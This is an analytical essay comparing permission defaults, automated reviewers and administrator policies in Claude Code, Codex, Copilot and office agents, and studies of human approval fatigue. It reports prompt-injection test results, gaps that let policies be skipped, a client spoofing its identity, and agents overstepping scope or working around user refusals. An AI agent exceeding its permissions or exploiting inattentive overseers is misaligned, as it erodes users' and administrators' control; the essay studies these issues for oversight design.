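Two competing coding agents have similar automatic reviewers but different defaults. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turns its reviewer on by default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on themselves, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Someone also has to switch on automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to the company's description of how it runs Codex (OpenAI, 2026).

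| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting setting | On unless someone has configured another mode | On for new users, opt-in for existing ones | Opt-in as of May 2026 |
| What the reviewer handles | Most shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project | Actions that allowlists and the sandbox don't already cover | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | User messages and tool calls | The action in context, plus project files it chooses to open | The planned action and recent context |
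| What happens to risky actions | The agent tries another way or asks; manual approval returns after repeated blocks | The agent gets an explanation and tries another way; some blocks reach the user | Codex stops them for review |

Cursor's reviewer can open files because a command such as "python script.py" may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the script contains. Anthropic's classifier can evaluate a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but it does not receive the contents of files that the agent only read. Cursor's approach gives the reviewer more information, but presumably also exposes it to any instructions an attacker has hidden in those files.

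Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption. Users are therefore rarely interrupted, but these figures don't measure how many dangerous actions get through.

Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code and Codex on attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the reviewer prevented more than two thirds of them. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded in bypassPermissions mode, which has no reviewer. Most of the gap between the products in this test therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of how much Claude Code's reviewer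 adds.

### Whether the user decides

In all three products, the user can normally change the setting, and in Claude Code it takes one keyboard shortcut. Even so, the developer's influence over the agent's autonomy goes beyond choosing the default.

The conclusion holds for people who know about the setting and have a view on it. One example is Vonk, a developer who chose auto mode in June, knowing what it did. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) objects to the August change because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

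That group can be very large. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes collecting settings files from Microsoft Word users, fewer than 5% of whom had changed anything. Word's automatic saving was off by default, and people Spool's team interviewed assumed Microsoft had a reason. This was an informal survey of one program, but research on other choices points the same way. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had a considerable effect on average (about 0.68 standard deviations), though it varied widely and some studies found none.

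Agent users seem to change their settings more often than Word users do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. About 62% had used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Moving those sessions to auto mode would add review. If half or more of an agent's users adjust its permissions, the developer's default seems to matter much less.

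This is a serious reply, but the figures come from a period when the default was to ask. Every prompt interrupted users, reminded them that they could change the setting and gave them a reason to do so. Claude Code even added "switch to auto mode" to some of its prompts. Auto mode has no comparable interruption, so a user whose agent quietly does slightly too much may not think about permissions until something breaks. Nearly all the changes were also towards fewer questions, which shows that people will change a default that annoys them, but not that they will restore an approval step they no longer see. The share of users who went back to Manual after 14 August would be far better evidence, but the August announcement came too early to include it.

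A permissive default probably has more influence than a cautious one, because a cautious default repeatedly gives people reasons to change it. A developer that switches from a cautious default to a permissive one therefore gains influence over the autonomy level, even though every setting remains available.

### From 500 to 5,000 euros

Suppose the software firm raises the invoice agent's default threshold from 500 to 5,000 euros in an update. A thousand employers use the product, and 300 of them have set their own threshold. If the firm copies Anthropic, those 300 keep their setting and the other 700 get the new default. If each of the 700 pays forty bills a month between 500 and 5,000 euros, 28,000 payments a month lose their approval step without any of those employers changing a setting. If the firm copies Cursor, only new customers start at 5,000.

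Some of the 700 employers may have found the old threshold sensible and left it alone. In the software, their settings look the same as those of employers that never opened the settings page, because neither group changed anything. Employers that wanted the old threshold could have protected themselves by entering 500 by hand, but few people think to do that when the box already shows 500.

The firm also has a weaker case than Anthropic had. Anthropic replaced the user's approval with an automated reviewer and published tests of it, whereas raising a threshold removes the clerk's approval without replacing it. A payment to the wrong account may also be impossible to recover, while a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. For work that involves money, Anthropic advises people who use Claude in a browser to supervise it closely and review what it does, or to consider approving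 each step manually.

A more careful update would hold the first bill between 500 and 5,000 euros and ask the clerk, or whoever is allowed to choose, which threshold to use from then on. Similarly, the first time Claude Code tries to read a file outside the project in auto mode, it asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads, and it can remember the answer. Without such a question, the firm sets the new autonomy level for 700 employers, and only those who notice can change it back.

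## What an employer's administrators can forbid and what employees can still choose

An administrator at one of those 700 employers could bring back the 500-euro threshold either as a default, which clerks could raise, or as a maximum, which they could only lower. Coding agents now offer administrators both kinds of control, and their makers document fairly precisely what happens when an employee wants a different setting.

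### Requirements and managed defaults

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of control, which Codex keeps in separate files. Employees can't override requirements. Codex applies managed defaults each time it starts, even if the employee's launch command sets different values. Employees can change these defaults during a session, but the changes last only until Codex next starts.

A managed default is therefore more persistent than an ordinary default, which people need to change only once. It still doesn't cap autonomy, because an employee can switch to a higher level every morning.

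### How a conflict resolves

Suppose the employer's programmers use Codex, and the administrator writes this policy:

```
# Requirements
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

# Managed defaults
approval_policy = "on-request"
sandbox_mode = "read-only"
```

The sandbox mode limits what Codex can change. In read-only mode it can't edit files, and in workspace-write mode it can edit files in the project. The administrator has left out a third mode, danger-full-access, which removes the local sandbox restrictions. The approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for permission, and the administrator has left out the "never" option.

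Call the set of allowed modes A, the managed default d and the employee's pick u. Codex resolves them as follows:

1. If the employee picks nothing, d applies. It has to be in A, because Codex rejects a managed default that breaks a requirement.
2. If u is in A, u applies for that session.
3. If u is not in A, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the employee.

On Monday a programmer starts Codex in read-only mode and then switches to workspace-write. The employer's administrators allow that mode, so the change takes effect. On Tuesday the programmer launches Codex with full access, which the administrators forbid, so Codex runs in a permitted mode instead and notifies the programmer. According to OpenAI, the Codex interface doesn't let anyone select a forbidden value, so conflicts like Tuesday's come mainly from launch commands and settings files.

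The most permissive mode an administrator allows is the ceiling on the agent's autonomy. But an administrator can also exclude the cautious options. One Codex requirement covers who reviews approval requests, and if an administrator lists only the automatic reviewer, employees can't choose to review requests themselves. This sets a minimum autonomy level, as Perplexity did for Comet users.

Requirements cover only the fields that the administrator fills in. Codex lets administrators write different policies for different groups, but an employee who belongs to two groups gets only the first policy that matches. Suppose the policy for contractors matches first and limits the sandbox to read-only, while the policy for the finance team limits approvals to "on-request". A contractor on the finance team gets only the contractor policy, and can therefore set approvals to "never" unless a policy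 on the machine itself forbids it.

Codex also has permission profiles, which are named bundles of access rights. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator lists the allowed profiles, Codex denies all others, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

Claude Code applies the same idea to individual actions. It puts the administrator's and the employee's rules together through its usual order of deny, ask and allow. Suppose the administrator blocks curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, requires approval for "git push" and lets the project's tests run without asking. A programmer then adds some rules of their own:

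| Action | Administrator's rule | Programmer's rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download a file with curl | Deny | Allow | Blocked |
| Upload code with "git push" | Ask | Allow | Claude Code asks |
| Run the tests | Allow | Deny | Blocked |
| Build the program | None | Allow | Runs without asking |

The programmer can tighten any of the administrator's rules but can't loosen a deny or ask rule. They can also grant new permissions wherever the administrator has no rule, as with the build.

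The administrator can close that gap with a lock that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in employees' own files. In Manual mode, Claude Code would then ask before building the program. But the lock also discards the programmer's deny rule, so Claude Code would now run the tests without asking. Anthropic advises administrators who use the lock to move any deny and ask rules they rely on into the central policy.

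### Three coding agents compared

GitHub added the first control of this kind for Copilot, its coding assistant, in June 2026. The control let administrators ban the mode that skips all approval prompts in Copilot's command-line tool and the VS Code editor (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*). The central settings file became generally available on 1 July (GitHub, *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026). By November, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* listed far more controls, which the table includes.

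| What the administrator wants to control | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running with no approvals | Can ban bypassPermissions | Can leave "never" off the allowed list | Can ban bypass mode (since June 2026) |
| Fewer approvals by the employee | Can ban auto mode | Can forbid or require automatic review | Can ban assisted permissions, which let safe commands run without manual approval |
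| Particular commands | Deny, ask and allow rules | Rules that forbid or prompt, but never allow | Deny, ask and allow rules |
| The sandbox | Can require it | Can limit it to certain modes | Can require it and forbid leaving it |
| The starting mode | Can set a default | Can set a default, reapplied at each start | Can set a default; sessions start with manual approval if policy blocks it |

Claude Code, Copilot and Codex all let an administrator forbid an agent from running without approvals. They differ mainly in how they treat options the administrator's rules don't mention. In Claude Code and Copilot, an administrator bans modes one at a time. Copilot's ban on bypass mode leaves assisted permissions available, and Claude Code has separate bans for bypassPermissions and auto mode. An employer that had banned only bypassPermissions before March 2026 had no ban on auto mode, which later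 became the default, when Anthropic introduced it. An allowlist like the one for Codex profiles avoids this problem, but employees must wait for an administrator to approve anything new.

As documented, Copilot has the strictest ask rule of the three. If an administrator requires approval for an action, Copilot asks every time, even in bypass mode or when the employee has saved an earlier approval. An employer that wants its clerk to look at every large payment needs a rule like this, because otherwise the clerk could remove the check by clicking "don't ask again" once.

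In both Claude Code and Copilot, the model an administrator sets is only a default. Employees can pick another one for a session, although Claude Code has a separate list that restricts the choice. Switching models may change how often the agent consults employees.

### An office agent

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings, writes documents and posts in Teams. According to Microsoft, administrators can decide who has access, which plugins and models are available, whether Cowork may use the browser and which sites it may visit. They can also set spending limits and see browser tasks in an audit log.

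According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork asks the employee for approval before a sensitive action such as sending an email. The employee can approve that one action, cancel it or choose "Don't ask again", which covers similar actions for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's administrator guide lists no setting that removes this option or requires a prompt for a particular action.

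These controls mostly limit Cowork's agency, meaning what it is able to do. If the invoice agent had only these controls, the administrator could remove or keep its payment plugin, but couldn't require the clerk's approval above 500 euros.

Anthropic's similarly named office agent, Claude Cowork, gives administrators more control over approvals. An organisation-wide setting, off by default, lets employees give standing approval to tools that can change data in connected services. While it is off, the option is greyed out, Claude Cowork ignores standing approvals that employees saved earlier, and they have to approve these tools again for each task. Microsoft's Cowork uses Claude models for most of its work, so the difference between the two products comes from the software around the model.

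### Where the vendors say their policies stop

OpenAI describes the delivery of cloud-managed requirements to employees' machines as "best-effort". Codex first looks for a saved copy of the requirements that hasn't expired. If it finds none, it tries to fetch them, and if that fails, it continues without the cloud requirements. This is probably rare, since Codex also needs a connection to reach its model, but it could happen if a firewall blocks only the policy server.

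Claude Code has a similar gap. If a machine has never received the server's policy and the fetch fails, the session continues without the policy and shows a warning. An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting unless it fetches a fresh copy, but then nobody at the company can start it when Anthropic's server is unreachable. GitHub has added a comparable setting to Copilot.

Even after a policy reaches an employee's machine, software on that machine has to enforce it. Anthropic calls its server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the employer doesn't manage, an employee can get around them without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends installing the policy through device-management software, because the operating system can then protect the policy file from changes. Employees with administrator rights can still edit the file,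 but the management software can restore the original on a schedule.

Installing policies on both the server and the device can also cause problems. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others, and the server ranks above the device. If an administrator has put deny rules in a file on every laptop and a colleague later uses the server to set a default model, Claude Code stops applying the deny rules. Its status screen shows which source it skipped, but it gives no warning. Administrators can set it to combine the sources instead. Codex does this by default, field by field.

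A policy's coverage also varies by machine and product. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that a policy file doesn't restrict machines that never receive it. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read a policy file stored on a laptop, and Claude Cowork doesn't fetch the Claude Code policy from the server.

### Personal accounts and unapproved tools

A Claude Code session gets the server-managed settings of whichever organisation owns the login or key it uses, so an employee who signs in with a personal account doesn't get the employer's settings. A company can also accidentally leave an automated job outside its Team or Enterprise account's policy by running it with a key from Anthropic's developer console, because that key belongs to a separate organisation. GitHub likewise applies its server-managed settings to people whose Copilot licence comes through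 the employer, and someone with several licences has to select the right one.

A policy on a device covers personal accounts, but only on that device. Employers can also restrict which accounts employees sign in with. OpenAI makes its own staff sign in to Codex through the company workspace, and Claude Code has a similar setting.

These controls don't extend to another company's agent. Anthropic says its managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover a programmer who uses the same model through a different tool. The clerk could also use Microsoft's preview of Cowork for personal accounts, which has similar features but isn't administered by the employer.

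It is uncertain how often employees do this. The most detailed figures are in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, which surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. Of the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, and 24% did so regularly. Meanwhile, 90% of the executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used.

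The 52% probably overstates unapproved agent use across a whole workforce. Every worker in the sample had used AI in the previous three months, and the question covered chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. Okta also sells software for managing access, so it benefits if employers worry about unapproved use. In a larger Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, up to a third used AI without IT oversight, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

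Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. That figure comes from a July and August 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not ordinary employees, so it is best read as what those leaders believed more than a year ago.

### Whether tight limits backfire

The main argument for central limits is that someone must answer for what the agents do. GitHub (2026) tells administrators that they are accountable for applying the same rules everywhere their developers work, and that governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface". A central policy also leaves a record. Anthropic's audit log shows which account changed a setting and refers to the old and new values, and Codex can log employees' requests, approval decisions and tool call results.

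If the invoice agent wrongly pays 1,800 euros, the employer could use records like these to find out whether an administrator had raised the ceiling, the clerk had raised their own threshold, or the clerk had approved that payment. Who pays for the mistake still depends on the law. If every clerk configures the agent alone and nobody logs the changes, the employer may never find out who made which decision.

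The argument against tight limits is that employees will switch to unapproved tools, where the employer can neither enforce limits nor keep a record of use. Okta argues that a stricter policy "will only be ignored if it hinders productivity" and recommends making the approved tools the easiest ones to use. Its survey offers some support, since 57% of workers who had used unapproved tools said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% hadn't known they needed approval. The software company PagerDuty similarly found that 66% of workers who had used AI had done so while believing company policy forbade it.

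These answers show that many people ignore a ban that exists only on paper. They are much weaker evidence about limits on autonomy, because "approval" in Okta's survey means permission to use a tool at all, not an agent's prompt before an action. The most common reasons were that people found it easier to use their own accounts (80%) and that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). Looser permission settings in the approved agent would do little to change either. A better test would compare unapproved use before and after an employer banned a mode such as bypassPermissions, but none of these surveys did that.

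Country differences don't settle whether strict rules backfire either. In Okta's survey, 67% of American workers had used unapproved tools, compared with 31% in France and 32% in Germany. Stricter workplace rules might explain the lower French and German figures, which would be evidence against backfiring. But slower adoption or less willingness to admit using such tools might also explain them.

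*Cyber Pulse* recommends both offering employees secure alternatives and blocking unauthorised apps. That seems sensible, and the right balance probably depends on how easily employees can move their work to another agent. A programmer can copy a project into one in minutes. The clerk's agent needs access to the employer's payment system, which a personal agent doesn't have, so the employer can keep its 2,000-euro ceiling with little risk that the clerk will make payments another way. The clerk can more easily move invoice reading and matching to a personal account, and a tight limit on that work would protect less money and give the clerk more reason to switch.

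No setting in the approved agent would stop a clerk from giving a personal agent the login to the company's bank. This is plausible, since 16% of the workers in Okta's survey had shared login details or passwords with an AI tool in the previous six months. The employer could instead have its bank require a second person to approve payments above 2,000 euros, whichever agent started them.

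## When a user's approval is a real decision

Like a bank's rule that a second person must approve large payments, the 500-euro threshold protects the employer only if the clerk looks at the payment before approving it. If the clerk clicks "approve" on everything, the level 4 invoice agent is in practice paying bills of any size by itself. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for level 4. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could take advantage of an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

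### Four conditions

People debating autonomous weapons faced this problem about a decade ago. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really exercising human control. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) called for informed, conscious decisions, enough information about the target and the weapon, and trained operators. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) added that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond properly.

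Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, extended this work to high-risk AI in general. In their account, an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. How much of each they need depends on the stakes. For an agent's approval prompt, this work supports four conditions:

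1. The user understands what the action will do.
2. The user has the time and attention to judge it.
3. The user can refuse at a reasonable cost.
4. If the permission is a standing one, the user knows what it will cover.

The third condition is stricter than any in Sterz and colleagues' definition. They distinguish fake options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from real but unattractive ones, such as halting a whole production line, and say that only the fake ones deprive the overseer of power. But the consequences of refusing also affect who sets the autonomy level. If every refusal means an hour of paperwork, and the employer judges the clerk by the number of invoices paid, the employer has largely decided the clerk's answer in advance.

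The fourth condition is needed because "don't ask again" covers actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a programmer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent changed other projects too. It stayed within its permissions, but the programmer hadn't expected them to cover those projects.

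A user who meets all four conditions at first can later stop meeting them, even if the software stays the same, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. According to Sterz and colleagues, this bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. An agent's user usually has something else to do, since users have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

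### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate can't show whether users click through by reflex. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and three of them are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those three and an inattentive user who refuses three at random both have an approval rate of 97%. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which may be true, but it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

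Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in bypassPermissions mode. This can be a real decision, for example if the user has put the agent in a sandbox and knows what it can reach. It can also be a way to avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Prompts that gave the user too little information, such as a request to run a script with no indication of what the script would do, contributed to 31. Since people mostly report things that went wrong, these counts don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

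### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

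The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier had both been required to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. On this evidence, a person who sees every prompt stops very few commands that a working classifier would miss.

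The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got past 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

A bigger problem is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer who sees a command that would delete their own work has a much stronger reason to stop it than someone paid to work on a disposable project. The 13.6% is probably too low for ordinary use, though nobody knows by how much. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only about 41%. The classifier's 89% may also be too high, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The classifier did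 somewhat worse on the 52 real cases of Claude overstepping.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where users had something at stake. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes and may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

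### Studies from outside Anthropic

Independent researchers have found similar habits, mostly by asking people about them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, so general carelessness doesn't explain the habit. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

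In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. They also treat the decline over a session as a hypothesis for future work, so Anthropic's experiment is still the main evidence for it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what would happen if reviewers do tire. In the model, asking more often can make a system less safe, because each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

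*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the clerk's situation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

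| How the group gave permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved or denied every action | 18 | About 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | About 54% |
| Set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | About 40% |

The people who set their own rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

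Yan's first group caught about 60% of the bad actions, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. Neither group had anything real at stake, so the artificial setting can't fully explain the testers' poor result. Yan's participants had good reason to keep looking, because they answered at most 18 prompts, in plain language that gave the amount or recipient, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. But fewer prompts alone didn't make people more careful. The group that set rules saw fewer prompts than the first group and approved more, and Yan can't say why.

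### Should users set the level at all?

These findings might seem to show that users shouldn't set an agent's autonomy level. The argument would go like this:

1. An approval sets the level only if it is a real decision.
2. Most approvals of an agent's actions are not real decisions.
3. An automated reviewer catches more dangerous actions than users do.
4. Whoever catches more dangerous actions should decide how freely the agent acts.
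5. So users should not set the level.

The first premise follows from the conditions above. The second is plausible for command prompts in long coding sessions but much less certain elsewhere, as Yan's first group shows. It also covers only one way of supervising an agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users were more likely to turn on full automatic approval. Some experienced users had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work. Many of these interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections.

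The third premise has good support for clearly dangerous commands, though the best evidence comes from the company that makes the reviewer.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Deciding how freely an agent should act requires knowing what the user wants as well as what is dangerous. A $25 lounge pass is harmless, but whether the agent should buy it depends on what the traveller wants. An automated reviewer has to get that information from the user, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its known mistakes by assuming consent that the user hadn't given. The findings are a good reason to stop relying on users to check hundreds of individual commands, but they don't show that someone else should decide what the agent is for, what it may spend or when it must stop.

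### Asking about plans instead

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so the problem with approvals may be what users are asked to approve. If people judge plans better than single actions, a developer could ask them to approve plans and have an automated reviewer check the actions.

The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users judge plans better than commands. Plans may be worse on average, or users may reject more of them because asking for another takes little effort. A fair test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people notice it, as Anthropic did with commands.

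Still, there are reasons to expect plans to work better. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky command. Developers can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan, before the agent has done any work. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting.

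A plan also fits the four conditions fairly well. It usually describes the work in terms the user knows, it arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, and refusing it wastes little work. But the user knows what their approval covers only if the agent keeps to the plan. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The user couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The harness therefore needs to enforce the limits of an approved plan and ask again before the agent goes beyond them.

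The question should also be concrete. In Yan's experiment, the people who set rules had to decide about spending or deleting in general, without knowing which cases would come up, and most of them put off the decision.

### The clerk's 201st invoice

Suppose the clerk has approved 200 invoices in a row on the last afternoon of the month, at about 30 seconds each. The next is a bill for 1,900 euros from a regular supplier, but it lists a new bank account. The prompt shows the supplier's name, the amount and two buttons, "approve" and "refuse".

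The clerk's approval fails all four conditions. The clerk doesn't fully understand the action, because the prompt doesn't show that the account has changed. Thirty seconds is enough to check an ordinary bill but not to phone the supplier. Refusing may mean filling in a form and explaining a late payment, while approving takes one click. If there is also an "always approve this supplier" button, the clerk can't tell whether it would cover a bill for 23,000 euros or another change of account.

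The other 200 approvals may all have been correct, and the clerk may have checked every one. To find out, the employer could borrow Anthropic's method. It would make sure no money can leave the account, plant fake invoices with wrong bank details at random points in the day, and count how many the clerk stops. Without such a test, the software firm shouldn't treat 200 approvals as a sign that the clerk wants a higher threshold. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference.

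The firm could also change what it asks the clerk to approve. Each morning, the agent could present one plan for the day's 201 payments. The harness would compare every bill with its purchase order and the supplier's known bank account. If 195 matched, the clerk could approve them together, for exactly the amounts and accounts listed. The other six would appear separately, each with the reason it didn't match. At ten minutes each, they would take an hour, less than the 100 minutes the clerk now spends clicking. The clerk would also have time to phone the supplier about the new account.

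If the firm keeps the old prompt and the employer keeps the same workload, their choices, rather than the clerk's clicks, set the agent's autonomy level. That level is close to 5 for every bill that reaches the clerk late in the day.

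## Running a company's model in another party's agent software

The software firm writes the clerk's approval prompt because it builds the harness. If the agent runs on Claude, the firm reaches the model through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its replies. Claude Code's permission modes, prompts and automated reviewer are part of Claude Code, not the model, so the agent has no 500-euro check unless the firm builds one.

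Anthropic keeps other kinds of influence over the agent:

| What Anthropic can affect | In Claude Code | In another company's harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's trained behaviour | Applies | Applies, but a question from the model may reach nobody |
| Permission modes and automated review | Anthropic builds them and picks the default | Missing unless the other company builds its own |
| Usage terms | Apply | Apply |
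| Price | Flat subscription or payment per use | Mostly payment per use |
| Access to the model | Anthropic can withdraw it | Anthropic can withdraw it |
| View of what the agent does | Whole sessions | Single requests and their context |

Anthropic has withdrawn access to its models several times. In June 2025 it gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct supply of Claude models, according to VentureBeat. That August it cut off OpenAI for using Claude in ways Anthropic considered competitive. Withdrawing access can shut an agent down or force its maker to switch models, but it can't lower the agent's autonomy from level 5 to level 4.

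### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

In 2026 Anthropic used its control over access and price against other parties' agent software. Individual Claude subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, while the API charges by the token, a small unit of text. Heavy users save a lot with a subscription. One Hacker News user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. Some people wanted to pay the subscription price without using Claude Code. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let them do this by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

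Anthropic blocked this in January. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that the company had tightened its safeguards against such spoofing. Its abuse filters also banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic began reversing those bans. OpenCode responded with its own $200 plan and support for OpenAI subscriptions.

In February, Anthropic added to its consumer terms the rule that people could use login tokens from Free, Pro and Max accounts only in Claude Code and Claude.ai, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. Around 12 February, Google restricted Gemini subscribers without warning for sending requests through OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for running agents continuously, according to the same timeline. That account is second-hand, and Google's reasons are less well documented than Anthropic's.

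On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, according to an email to customers reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*. Subscribers could still run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid by the token, either through the API or as "extra usage" on top of their plan.

In May, Anthropic announced that outside tools could use subscriptions again from 15 June, but only through a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) puts the credit at $20 to $200 for individual plans, with usage charged at API prices and unused credit expiring each month. The credit would also have covered scripted runs of Claude Code. Theo Browne, a developer who makes videos about AI, calculated that users of certain outside tools would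 get 25 times less for their money. Zed, whose code editor works with Claude, called the plan "a major cost increase" for heavy users of agents.

The separate credit never took effect. On 15 June, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* announced that it was paused and that "third-party app usage" still counted towards ordinary subscription limits. But that didn't apply to every outside harness. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes signing in to Pi, an independent coding agent, with a Claude account and seeing a warning that Anthropic would charge by the token. Perhaps Anthropic treated apps built with its own agent toolkit differently from independent harnesses.

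In October, Anthropic began giving some subscribers monthly API credits on top of their plans. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 for Max subscribers and up to $500 for a team, but nothing for Pro. Since the credits work through the API, subscribers can spend them in another party's agent software. Anthropic still forbids other developers to route requests through their users' individual subscriptions.

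### Telemetry, capacity and price

Shihipar's stated reason in January was that outside harnesses caused problems Anthropic couldn't diagnose. Acidbath quotes him as saying they produced unusual traffic "without any of the usual telemetry", meaning the usage data that Claude Code sends back to Anthropic. When such a harness failed, users often blamed the model.

Anthropic's stated reason in April was capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company hadn't designed its subscriptions for these tools' usage patterns and was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

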